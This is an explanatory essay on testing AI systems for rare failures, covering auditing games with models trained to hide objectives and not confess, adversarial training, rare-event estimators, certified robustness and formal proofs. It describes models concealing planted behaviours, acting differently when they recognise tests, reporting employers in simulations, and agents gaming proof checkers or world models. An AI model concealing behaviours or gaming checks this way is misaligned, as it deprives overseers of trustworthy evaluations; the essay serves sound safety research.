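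The realism of a simulation also affects what developers can conclude from a failure. In some audits, models tried to report their employer for dumping clean water into the ocean, although the documents said that the water was harmless. Anthropic suspects that the models were playing a part in what they took for a story. The failure shows what the models did in the simulation, but the developer still has to ask whether they would do the same in use.

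### Calibrating a searcher with planted failures

To interpret a search that finds nothing, the owner needs an estimate of $s$, the chance that the searcher would have found a failure if one existed. One way to get it is to train test models with known failures, hide the details from the searcher, and count how many it finds. In an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, four human teams investigated a model without knowing that its developers had trained it to pursue a hidden objective, and three found the objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a similar model for others to practise on (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

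A single model gives a very rough calibration. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The models do not admit to the behaviour when asked directly. The benchmark includes an investigator agent that can use various auditing tools, so researchers can see which tools help it most. It also reports a gap between how well tools perform on their own and how much they help the agent, so a developer should calibrate the whole searcher, including the agent that operates the tools.

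The rule of three also limits what a perfect result on such a benchmark can show about the searcher. If a searcher finds all 14 kinds of behaviour, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 19%, assuming that the 14 are a random sample of the failures that matter. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% would take about 300 planted failures with no miss. With a miss rate of 19%, a search that found nothing would lower the owner's probability that a leak exists from 10% to about 2%, which is useful but far from enough to rule the leak out.

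Planted failures also give automated researchers a benchmark for improving the searcher. The share of planted failures that a searcher finds is an ordinary average score, and a few hundred test models would be enough to detect a moderate improvement. The developer would need to withhold some kinds of planted failure from the agents, because they might learn to recognise the particular behaviours they are shown.

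Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. Developers usually plant a behaviour with a short burst of extra training, which can leave traces that a natural failure would not. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* gives some indirect evidence for this. It compares a model's weights before and after such training, finds that a small part of the difference in weights accounts for most of the change in behaviour, and uses this to isolate what the developer planted. A flaw that emerged gradually over the whole of training might not leave such traces, so a searcher that looks for them could do well on planted failures and poorly on natural ones.

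Sheshadri and colleagues partly address this by varying their test models. They used several training techniques, included subtle as well as overt behaviours, and trained the models not to confess. Training a model to conceal a behaviour can make that behaviour harder to find than an accidental flaw. At the extreme, a developer could hide the leak behind a long random phrase that no one is likely to guess. The measured value of $s$ therefore depends heavily on what the developer plants. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that its audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. This is encouraging about overt sabotage, but it is weaker evidence that the audits would catch subtle sabotage.

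Developers can also calibrate a searcher on natural failures when runs take little compute. Uesato and colleagues ran up to 20 million random episodes to learn how often their agents failed, and could then compare the results of their guided tests with that rate. For an agent that takes a lot of compute to run, a developer could test the searcher on an older version whose failures users have since reported, though this would leave out failures that users never noticed.

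### Training away the failures that a search finds

Once a search has found some leaks, the developer can train the agent not to repeat them. Adversarial training alternates between finding failures and training on them, in the hope that the model also learns to avoid failures nobody has found. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research tried this in 2022 on a deliberately simple task. A language model continued a story, and a second model, the classifier, had to block every continuation in which a character was injured. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

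Contractors first attacked the classifier by writing injurious passages until one got past it. The researchers then had GPT-3 paraphrase the successful passages. Finally, they gave the contractors a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's estimate of injury. The researchers trained a new classifier after each round. The table shows how long contractors took on average to find a failure before and after all the rounds of training.

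| Attackers | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training roughly doubled the time attackers needed to beat the classifier. Classifiers trained only on the earlier attacks also took longer to beat with the tool, so part of the gain carried over between kinds of attack. The remaining failures seemed less severe to a researcher who rated small samples without knowing which classifier they came from. Most attacks that beat the final classifier also beat the earlier ones, which suggests that training removed old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

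But 26 minutes is not long for a determined attacker, and the final classifier showed no improvement on ordinary stories. In a fresh sample of 100,033 passages, contractors labelled 2,447 as injurious. The original and final classifiers each missed two. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* therefore says that the training did not reduce the random failure rate. However, the test could have missed a real improvement, because at a miss rate of around one in 1,000, detecting a halving of that rate takes about 47,000 injurious passages per classifier, nearly twenty times as many as the researchers had.

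Redwood Research also regretted the positive tone of its first announcement, because severe failures remained. After the paper came out, one of the researchers used the tool to find a failure in about 40 minutes. In the passage he wrote, a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, but the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to let it through.

Redwood Research suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. Contractors had often reused the same simple tricks, and most of their examples were borderline, so the classifier had little training on the worst cases. It was also a small model that did not learn its adversarial examples well. Redwood thought that more frequent retraining might have forced the attackers to find new tricks, and that they should have aimed for the most severe injuries. It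 did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, because the execution had too many flaws.

More recent evidence leaves the question open. The fix for sycophancy in Zhang and colleagues' *A3* worked much better on the agent's own queries than on an established benchmark. However, the winning methods in Chen and colleagues' main experiments also improved most of the results on tests outside the search.

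To test whether the coding agent's fix generalised, the developer can run a second searcher before and after the fix and keep its findings out of training. The second searcher should use different models and different kinds of scenario, since a copy of the first would miss the same leaks. If it finds leaks as quickly as before, the training has probably removed only those the first searcher could find. If it takes ten times as long, the fix has generalised at least to the kinds of leak the second searcher can find. Once the developer trains on the second searcher's findings too, the next test needs a third searcher.

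## Estimating failure rates too small to count

A successful search gives the owner of the coding agent examples of leaks but no leak rate. The searcher looks where leaks are likely, so a much larger share of its runs end in a leak than in ordinary use. But if the owner knows how strongly the search favoured each run, they can correct for this with importance sampling, which draws runs from an altered distribution where failures are common and then reweights the results to estimate the true rate.

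Let $p(x)$ be the probability of run $x$ in the distribution the owner cares about, $q(x)$ its probability in the altered distribution, and $C(x)$ the judge's label, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

$$P_{x \sim p}[\,C(x)=1\,] = \sum_x p(x)\,C(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C(x)\right],$$

so each failure counts as $p/q$ instead of 1. Suppose the agent leaks once in a million runs, and an altered version makes every leak 100,000 times as likely. In 1,000 runs of the altered version, the owner sees about 100 leaks, each with a weight of $10^{-5}$, and the estimate is

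$$\frac{100 \times 10^{-5}}{1{,}000} = 10^{-6}.$$

It will typically be off by about 10%. Direct counting needs about 100 million runs for the same precision.

The estimate misses any kind of leak that the altered version doesn't produce. Suppose the agent also sends out an encoded password in two runs per million, and the altered version never does. The true rate is then three in a million, but the estimate stays at one in a million, and the owner can't tell from the sample that it is too low.

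In theory, the estimate is correct on average if the altered version has any chance of producing each kind of leak, but every individual estimate can still be wrong. If the altered version sends an encoded password once in 10 million runs, then 9,999 out of 10,000 owners who draw 1,000 runs will see no encoded leak and get an estimate that is too low. The remaining owner will see one with a weight of 20, which alone raises the estimate to 2%, which is too high.

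Researchers have developed different methods for failures that few inputs cause and for failures that depend on the model's random choice of words.

### Failures that few inputs cause

Wu and Hilton started this line of work for language models in 2024. They removed chance from the output by always taking the model's most likely next token. The inputs were short random strings from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, or capital letters after the words "He screamed:". A "failure" meant that the model chose a particular next token. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with billions of direct runs. Each estimation method could then use only as much compute as 65,536 runs.

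One kind of importance sampling measures how much each input token raises the target's logit (the score a model gives a candidate next token) and samples the helpful tokens more often. Another takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time where the target's logit is high, so it can also find tokens that help only in combination. In tests, the token-by-token method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Both did better than direct sampling, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that they often return zero for the rarest targets because they never sample an input that produces the target.

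Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a method that needs no such input. It records the model's final activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its logits, on many random inputs. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. It did worse than importance sampling in the tests.

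Wu and Hilton still see promise in the approach, because some failures are practically impossible to find even though their probability is easy to estimate. If a model outputs a 256-bit cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but one in $2^{256}$ is a good estimate of how often that hash occurs.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely a model is to fail on the most dangerous of the millions of queries that users will send, rather than on an average one. They start from each test query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. As Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, the forecaster then converts each $p$ to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and keeps the ten highest. The forecaster fits a straight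 line to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach each score, and extends it to find the score that only one query in a million would reach. The forecaster expects a straight line because extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of a few shapes.

Along such a line, $-\ln p$ for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the owner tests 1,000 queries and finds that one in 100 makes the agent leak with a probability of at least one in 8.9 million, and one in 1,000 with a probability of at least one in 163,000. Between those two points, $-\ln p$ falls by a quarter, from 16 to 12. If it falls by another quarter with each further factor of ten, the worst of a million queries will make the agent leak about once in 160 attempts, a far higher rate than that of any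 query in the test.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts for increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of queries. Angell and colleagues note that Jones's team used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a stand-in for each $p$, because measuring $p$ by sampling would have taken a lot of compute.

Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast is usually somewhat too high, which is the safer error. It can be much too low when the test misses a rare but dangerous kind of query. If one query in 10,000 is a hostile bug report, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 real queries will contain about ten. The shape of the tail among ordinary queries gives no information about the hostile ones. Schwarzer and Niekum also found that, in real chatbot conversations, the shape of the tail varied a lot with the score and the sample size, so no single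 correction will suit every forecast. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or small beta tests, and tracking the highest elicitation probability after release as a warning of how close a model is getting to the failure.

### Failures that depend on the model's choice of words

When the prompt is fixed, the owner can alter the model instead. Angell and colleagues do this with activation steering. They average a model's activations over safe examples and over unsafe ones, then add the difference to its activations as it writes. This makes harmful answers more likely. To keep the altered model close to the original, they can blend the two models' token probabilities or let the original take over after the first few tokens. They choose the settings in a pilot on a tenth of the prompts, then draw 1,000 answers per prompt from the altered model and reweight them.

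The test gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them. The reweighted estimates generally agreed with direct counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

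Harmless-looking rewording changed the estimates greatly. For one request to the model Phi-4, a paraphrase raised the estimated rate from five in a trillion to 0.15%. A few thousand samples are enough to check the higher rate, but the direct counts used 10,000 samples, which is too few to check the lower one. The lower estimate may be so small because the steered model's harmful answers were unlike the ones Phi-4 would give.

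Reweighting becomes harder as outputs get longer, because an answer's weight is found by multiplying one probability ratio per token. If the altered model's token probabilities differ from the original's by 1%, always in the same direction, the ratios compound to a factor of about $10^{43}$ over 10,000 tokens. Angell and colleagues worked with single answers from models that do not reason at length, and a coding agent's run is much longer. For conversations, they propose adding a simulated user.

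Developers often also have a less safe version of a model, in which the failure is common. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) use such a version without reweighting. They blend the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a variant that no longer refuses harmful requests. As the original model's share of the blend rises, the compliance rate falls, and once the rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line. For example, if the compliance rate is 10% when the original's share is 50%, 1% when it is 60%, and 0.1% when it is 70%, extending the line to 100% gives an estimated rate of one in a million for the original model.

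They tested this by taking requests that the original model had refused in all of 100 attempts and predicting which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The predictions were as good as those from direct sampling with up to 30 times as many runs, and better than those from reweighting. This shows that the method ranks requests well, but not that each estimated rate is accurate.

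A commenter on the post describes how the estimate could go wrong. Suppose the less safe variant often calls users numbskulls but almost never buffoons, while the original says "numbskull" once in a million answers and "buffoon" once in 100,000. The line would track the rate of "numbskull" and predict one insult per million answers, when the true rate is eleven per million.

Reichherzer and colleagues build on this idea in ALE (amplify, locate and estimate). Safety training changes the log-probability of each next token. To amplify the failure, they reverse that change and continue past the original model until failures are common. To locate a good place to measure, they track how far the amplified model's answers have drifted from the original's, which requires no labels. They use the drift to judge where the log failure rate still follows a straight line, since the line bends when amplification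 goes so far that nearly every run fails.

They then label about 1,000 runs at that one point. The share of failures gives the rate there, and the token probabilities of the same failures give the slope. If $\alpha$ is the amount of amplification and $p_\alpha(y)$ the probability of output $y$, then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\ln P(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d}{d\alpha}\ln p_\alpha(y)\;\middle|\;y\text{ is a failure}\right].$$

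This holds because the failure rate $P(\alpha)$ is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs. For the model that compares secret tokens, one batch of 1,024 amplified runs contained 124 failures, which was enough to extrapolate the line back to both the original and the retrained model.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on 41 failure rates, 29 for short expressions and 12 for whole functions. Thirty-seven of its estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates down to a few in 100,000. Each batch took roughly 2,700 to 3,600 runs, including the unlabelled ones.

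They also reweighted the same batches, and the results show the weakness of importance sampling. For one function, the amplified sample contained none of the failing programs found by direct counting. Reweighting gave an estimate 77 times too low, while ALE's line was only 31% too high. For another, the amplified sample contained few of the real failures, and the line was about eight times too low. Where the sample contained nearly all of them, reweighting was usually more accurate than the line, which was once five times too high. An owner cannot tell which case applies without the direct count they wanted to avoid, though a large gap between the two estimates is a warning.

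*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler that needs no second model. It cuts an answer at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects that ending by a rule that makes answers with extreme scores common. As an illustration, the paper studies how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. The method needs a score that varies smoothly enough to guide the sampler. Readability meets this requirement better than whether an answer leaks a password, which is either true or false.

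### Splitting a rare failure into stages

The owner could also estimate the rate of a rare leak by splitting it into a series of more common steps. Suppose the agent opens the password file in one run in 100, copies the password into its notes in one in 100 of those, and sends the notes out in one in 100 of those. Multiplying the three rates gives a leak rate of one in a million. The owner starts 10,000 runs and saves the state of the 100 or so that open the file. The owner then runs 10,000 continuations from those saved states and saves the 100 or so that copy the password. Another 10,000 continuations from that second set of states produce about 100 leaks, after about 30,000 partial runs in total.

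The leaks are less independent than they look, because they all descend from the same 100 or so runs. The calculation also omits any leak that skips a stage, such as a password that appears in an error message.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the problem of skipped stages. The method starts many answers to one prompt, with equal weights that add up to 1, and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished answers into groups. It copies answers in promising groups that contain few of them and removes some from crowded groups. The answers then in each group share that group's weight, so the total stays the same. The estimated failure rate is the combined weight of the answers that end in failure. The original model generates all the text, and the estimate is correct on average however the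 answers are grouped, though better grouping makes it less noisy.

In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text about 12 times in a million. Liu and colleagues estimated this rate from 14,336 samples, grouping unfinished stories by the model's activations at first and by a toxicity score later. The best version of their method was as precise as direct counting would be with about twice as many samples. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was worse than direct counting, and random grouping was worse still. Over 40 repetitions, the best version's estimates averaged within 4% of the true rate, but their standard deviation was 20 in a million, larger than the rate itself, so an owner who ran it once would learn little.

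The method's samples can also be reused when the judge's definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity after sampling, so that more stories counted as failures. Estimates from their saved samples were still mostly accurate to within a few per cent. Angell and colleagues' method, using samples drawn for the old definition, gave an estimate 58% too low for the broadest new one, because it had concentrated on the most toxic stories.

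Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem of rare inputs. They move a population of activations, instead of texts, one level at a time towards activations that would produce the target token. This avoids most of the zero estimates, because they don't have to find an input that produces the token. But they have to fit a distribution to the activations that real inputs produce, and where the fit was poor, some estimates were far too low.

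### Scoring the estimates

To find out which of these methods is best, researchers need a measure of error that works for tiny numbers. Squared error hardly penalises someone who estimates one in a million when the truth is one in a billion. Wu and Hilton instead use a formula that depends only on the ratio of the true rate $p$ to the estimate $\hat p$:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

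This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting an honest estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu object that the adjustment uses the true rates, which nobody would have in practice.

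Their rule keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero finite and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. That choice can change which method scores best. With roughly equal penalties, their splitting method beat Wu and Hilton's recombined activations on two of the three models and tied on the third. With a heavy penalty for underestimates, the recombined activations could score better, because they usually overestimate.

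An owner deciding whether to release the agent would probably want the heavy penalty. For an automated search, ranking the methods correctly matters more, and an estimator that exaggerates every leak rate by the same factor still does that. The recombined activations give less scattered estimates than splitting, but they exaggerate most for the rarest targets, which makes the safest candidates harder to tell apart.

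AI agents could use the same benchmarks to improve the estimators. Where brute force can find the true failure rates, an estimator's error is an ordinary average score that agents can work to reduce. Whoever runs the search would have to choose the penalties carefully, because agents rewarded mainly for avoiding underestimates would tend to produce estimators that overestimate failure rates.

### What the owner has to supply

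| Method | Access needed | Source of the rarity | Lowest rate tested | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | Weights, exact input distribution | Inputs | 1 in a billion | Often zero for the rarest targets |
| Jones and colleagues | Elicitation probability of each query | Inputs | Worst query in up to 1,000 times as many queries | Too low if the test misses a dangerous kind of query |
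| Angell and colleagues | Weights | Outputs | About 1 in 10,000 | Misses failures the steered model doesn't write |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Token probabilities of the model and a less safe variant | Outputs | About 1 in 100,000, for ranking only | Misses failures the variant doesn't share |
| ALE | Token probabilities before and after training | Outputs | A few in 100,000 | 4 of 41 estimates off by more than a factor of three |
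| Weighted Ensemble | Activations, a graded score | Outputs | About 1 in 80,000 | Very noisy; poor grouping is worse than counting |
| Parulekar and Liu, splitting | Weights and activations | Inputs | 1 in a billion | Too low where the fitted distribution is wrong |

The lowest rates in the table are for single-token outputs from tiny models. For even roughly realistic answers, the lowest rate tested is around one in 100,000. None of the tests involved an agent working through a long task.

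All the methods need someone to specify the failure in advance. Most also need access that a developer has but an outside auditor may not. Like direct counts, the estimates hold only for the inputs tested, and they can mislead if the agent recognises that it is being tested.

A reliable judge is still essential. In the example with 1,000 altered runs, about 900 are harmless, with an average weight slightly above 1. If the judge wrongly flags one of these, the estimate rises by about 0.1 percentage points, which is a thousand times the true leak rate. However, a person can easily check the 100 or so flagged logs.

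None of these methods yields a certificate, meaning a proven bound that covers every input in a stated set, tested or not. The Alignment Research Center hopes to detect more kinds of failure by estimating failure rates without having to find inputs that cause the failures.

### Ranking methods by estimated leak rates

When many methods are tied with no recorded leaks, an automated search could use these estimates to rank them. ALE's estimates typically differ from the true rate by a factor of about 1.8 on short expressions and 2.4 on functions. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a log scale, ALE would rank two methods correctly 70% to 80% of the time when one leaks half as often as the other, and at least 97% of the time when one leaks a tenth as often. At a leak rate of one in 100,000, ranking 150 methods this way would take about half a million runs, while running each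 agent until it leaked would take about 15 million.

Capability researchers can also use such estimates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) aims to distinguish models that are right 99.9% of the time from those that are right 99.999% of the time, on benchmarks where both look nearly perfect.

However, the selection effect also applies here. If 150 methods all had the same leak rate, the one with the lowest estimate would seem five to ten times safer than it was. As with direct counts, re-estimating that method's rate from a fresh batch of runs corrects this.

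A search can exploit a blind spot in the estimator, just as it can exploit one in a judge, and a fresh batch doesn't help. If a training method leaves only encoded leaks that the amplified model never writes, the estimated failure rate will be near zero every time. Training can also change the shape of the curve that an extrapolation relies on. An estimator that is accurate for ordinary models may therefore be wrong for a model that a search selected for its low estimate.

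Wu and Hilton propose training a model to lower its estimated failure rate. They point out that this is essentially adversarial training when the estimate uses importance sampling, because the estimate then comes from inputs that make the model fail. Training on estimates from recombined activations might be something new, because it could reduce failures for which nobody has found an input. Their experiments compare estimates on fixed models, so they do not show what such training would do.

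In the closest test, Schwarzer and Niekum gave a language model a one-token password and told it never to reveal the password. Most prompts were harmless. A few were attacks, so rare that a small test set would usually contain none but a deployment-sized set would contain about three. They then trained the model to make the forecast from the small set match the worst results in the large one.

In its simplest form, this training often backfired. The forecasts were usually too high, so the model could make them accurate by becoming more likely to fail. Schwarzer and Niekum fixed this by blocking the parts of each update that would have raised a risk. With this change, the forecasts improved on new prompts, and the chance of a leak on the worst prompts fell. The model was about as safe as one trained directly on the same prompts. A similar experiment in a simulated grid world had much the same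 results.

This shows that optimising a quantity derived from an estimator can go wrong quickly, and that a simple constraint can help. But Schwarzer and Niekum minimised the error of a forecast, whereas a search for safer agents would minimise the forecast itself. None of these studies used a search to lower an estimated failure rate and then counted the remaining failures. Researchers could run that experiment now on a failure like the unsafe token comparison, where the outputs are short enough to count failures directly at rates of one in 100,000.

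Until then, the owner could use one estimator to guide the search and reserve a different one for the finalists, ideally one that amplifies failures in another way. If the limit is one failure in a million runs, the owner can still test the winner on 3 million fresh runs. If it is one in a billion, the same test would take 3 billion runs, which is too expensive, so the owner has to rely on estimates for a model that was chosen because its estimate was low.

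## Proofs and estimates computed from the model itself

A certificate is a proof about every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried, so it would give the owner of the coding agent stronger evidence than a count or an estimate. Even after three million clean runs, the next bug report could make the agent reveal the password. A proof covering all bug reports under 1,000 words would rule that out for those reports, but not for longer ones.

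A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, so a program can in principle work out what the network does on a whole set of inputs at once. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, distinguish exact methods from conservative ones. Exact methods determine whether any input in the set changes the network's answer. In 2019 they could handle networks with up to about 100,000 activations, but networks of that size had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

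Conservative methods scale better. Many track, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could take, but these ranges are often too wide. Suppose a neuron subtracts one number from another, and the two are always equal and between 0 and 1. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges has to allow for anything from −1 to 1. Over many layers, the ranges can become so wide that the method cannot certify a safe network.

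### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues got round this problem by not analysing the network at all. They take any image classifier $f$ and build a new classifier $g$ from it by majority vote. To classify an image $x$, they add random noise to many copies of it, run $f$ on each copy, and return the class that $f$ picks most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P[\,f(x+\varepsilon)=c\,], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

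Suppose $f$ picks the leading class with a probability of at least $p_A$, and any other class with a probability of at most $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every image within a distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

of $x$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

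The proof works because when an attacker alters the image slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies still mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose votes fastest as the cloud moves, and showed that even for that classifier the leading class keeps its majority anywhere within $R$.

For example, if $\sigma$ is 0.5, $p_A$ is 99% and $p_B$ is 1%, then $R$ is about 1.16. A distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change a thousand pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. Establishing the 99% with 99.9% confidence requires 688 noisy copies that all get the same answer. So a probability estimated from a modest sample yields a guarantee for every image in the region, including images that random noise would practically never produce.

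The sampling leaves a one-in-1,000 chance that the certificate is wrong. Reducing this to one in a billion only triples the number of copies needed. Enlarging the region takes far more copies. Doubling $R$ at the same noise level would take over 4 million, and $f$ would have to give the same answer on all of them. The developer could add stronger noise instead, but then $f$ makes more mistakes.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. For 49% of the test images, their classifier gave the right answer and they could certify that the answer would not change within a distance of 0.5 from the image. Without the certification requirement, the same classifier labeled 67% of images correctly. At a distance of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%. Each certificate required running the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of the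 image, which took 110 seconds.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network. It shows that an answer is stable, but a wrong answer can be stable too. It also covers only small changes in pixel values, whereas rotating a photograph can change nearly every pixel by a large amount. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote shares alone cannot support a guarantee beyond $R$. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have since certified regions of other shapes and have also proved negative results about smoothing.

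A guarantee for bug reports that differ from a known one by two or three words would be of little use to the owner of the coding agent, because an attacker can rewrite a report from start to finish without changing what it asks for. It is hard to see what region of inputs would be more useful. More general proofs about large language models still look distant. Paul Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, a post about rejoining the Alignment Research Center as its director, considers giving GPT-5.6 simple random mathematics problems. Nobody can analyse how the model works and predict how often it will solve them, so the only way to find out is to run it. If researchers cannot use the weights to predict how often even a common event happens, they are unlikely to be able to prove that a rare one never does.

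### Guaranteed safe AI

Stability is a property of a classifier's answers, but the owner cares about what the agent does to the company. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs about an AI system's effects on the world. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may rule out violations entirely or only bound their probability. Where neither is possible, the paper would accept an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier uses more computation.

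For the coding agent, the specification might be that no message leaving the company's network contains the password or anything from which someone could reconstruct it. The world model would describe the files, tools and network connections. The verifier would have to show that no sequence of commands leads to a forbidden message. If the proof covers every command the agent could issue, the verifier doesn't have to analyse the neural network. This works best when few commands can access the password, as when a separate program handles the login.

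Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this kind of assurance. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They want to follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate is now below 0.4% per decade. They credit the decline to a deeper theory of structures.

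However, the proof holds only for the world model. Suppose the model leaves out the error reports that the company's software sends to an outside monitoring service. The agent could then leak the password in an error report, even though the proof contains no mistake. The specification can also be incomplete, for example if it forbids sending the exact password but not encoded versions. A proof therefore shifts some of the risk from the agent's behaviour to the world model and the specification, which nobody has proved correct.

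A commenter on *Returning to ARC* raises this point against formal approaches to alignment in general. To judge whether an employee did what a manager intended, someone has to know why the manager made the request, whether the manager was mistaken, who else was affected and whether circumstances had changed. The commenter doubts that any general definition captures all this, and complains that researchers tend to hide the difficulty inside a term such as "specification" and then reason rigorously about everything else.

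Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this. They write that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general, and they require the world model to cover all effects relevant to the specification. To reduce the risk of error, they suggest using several specifications together, or a probability distribution over them, and defining harm separately for each context. They say the world model should err on the side of including effects that might not occur. They note that conclusions from tests depend on assumptions too.

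This reply is fairly convincing for the password, where a security engineer can list the ways out of the network and other engineers can check the list for omissions. It is much less convincing for a requirement that an agent never harm anyone, because several vague definitions of harm may all omit the same thing.

Proof and testing can also support each other. Suppose the owner is 99% sure that the world model and specification are right, and has no idea how often the agent leaks if they are wrong. By the earlier calculation for prior beliefs, about 3,700 clean runs would bring the chance of a leak on the next run below one in a million. But this works only if the tests can reveal what the world model leaves out. If the engineers who wrote the world model forgot about error reports, the judge that searches the logs for leaks may not check error reports either.

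### Proof as a signal for automated search

Formal proofs are useful for automated research, whether or not they concern neural networks, because a program can check them. Proof checkers such as Lean accept or reject each step according to fixed rules. If an AI agent writes a wrong proof, the checker rejects it and the developer loses some computing time. If the checker accepts the proof, it doesn't matter whether the agent understood the problem or how many attempts failed first.

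This removes the selection effect, at least for the proof itself. A false statement has no valid proof, so the owner can let agents make a million attempts and trust a proof that passes on the last attempt as much as one that passes on the first. People also don't have to read the proof, which helps if agents produce more work than people can review.

People still have to read the statement that the agents are trying to prove. If the world model contradicts itself, any specification follows from it. For example, one part might assume that the agent can't read the password file, while another has the agent read the file when it logs in. Agents that are allowed to edit the world model could introduce such a contradiction by keeping any edit that lets a proof pass. The owner should therefore settle the statement, including the world model, before the search starts. The agents might also exploit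 a bug in the proof checker, because they are searching for any proof it accepts, valid or not. Running proofs through a second, independently written checker is an easy precaution.

Proof checking can also provide too little feedback to guide a search. A checker rejects a nearly complete proof just as it rejects nonsense, and a failed search doesn't show that the statement is false. Agents can break a theorem into smaller lemmas and measure progress by how many they have proved, though the last lemma may be the only hard one.

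Certificates that come with a number are easier to improve step by step. Cohen and colleagues' 49% is the share of images with a correct and certified answer. Each certificate is a worst-case guarantee (apart from the small sampling error), but the share of images that get one is an ordinary average. They estimated this share from 500 images, to within about four percentage points. An automated search could train many classifiers and keep those with the highest certified share, as it would with any other benchmark. If developers had a meaningful certificate for a coding agent, they could optimize for it in the same way, even if no test ever produced a leak.

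### Estimating a failure rate from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes for something weaker than proof but more informative than sampling. It wants to estimate the failure rate $P_{x\sim D}[C(M(x))=1]$ by analysing the model $M$, the judge $C$ and the input distribution $D$, without having to see a failure. Such an estimate can be wrong because it relies on assumptions. For example, it may assume that two quantities are independent when nothing suggests a connection.

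Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose the analysis shows that a catastrophe occurs only if three conditions hold at once, that each holds in one run in a million, and that they are independent. The catastrophe rate is then one in $10^{18}$. About 3 million runs are enough for a rough estimate of the three rates, while counting catastrophes directly would take around $10^{18}$ runs. But the estimate depends heavily on independence. If the conditions share a cause that brings all three about once in 10 million runs, the estimate is too low by a factor of 100 billion. The analysis therefore has to show, from how the model works, that the conditions are independent.

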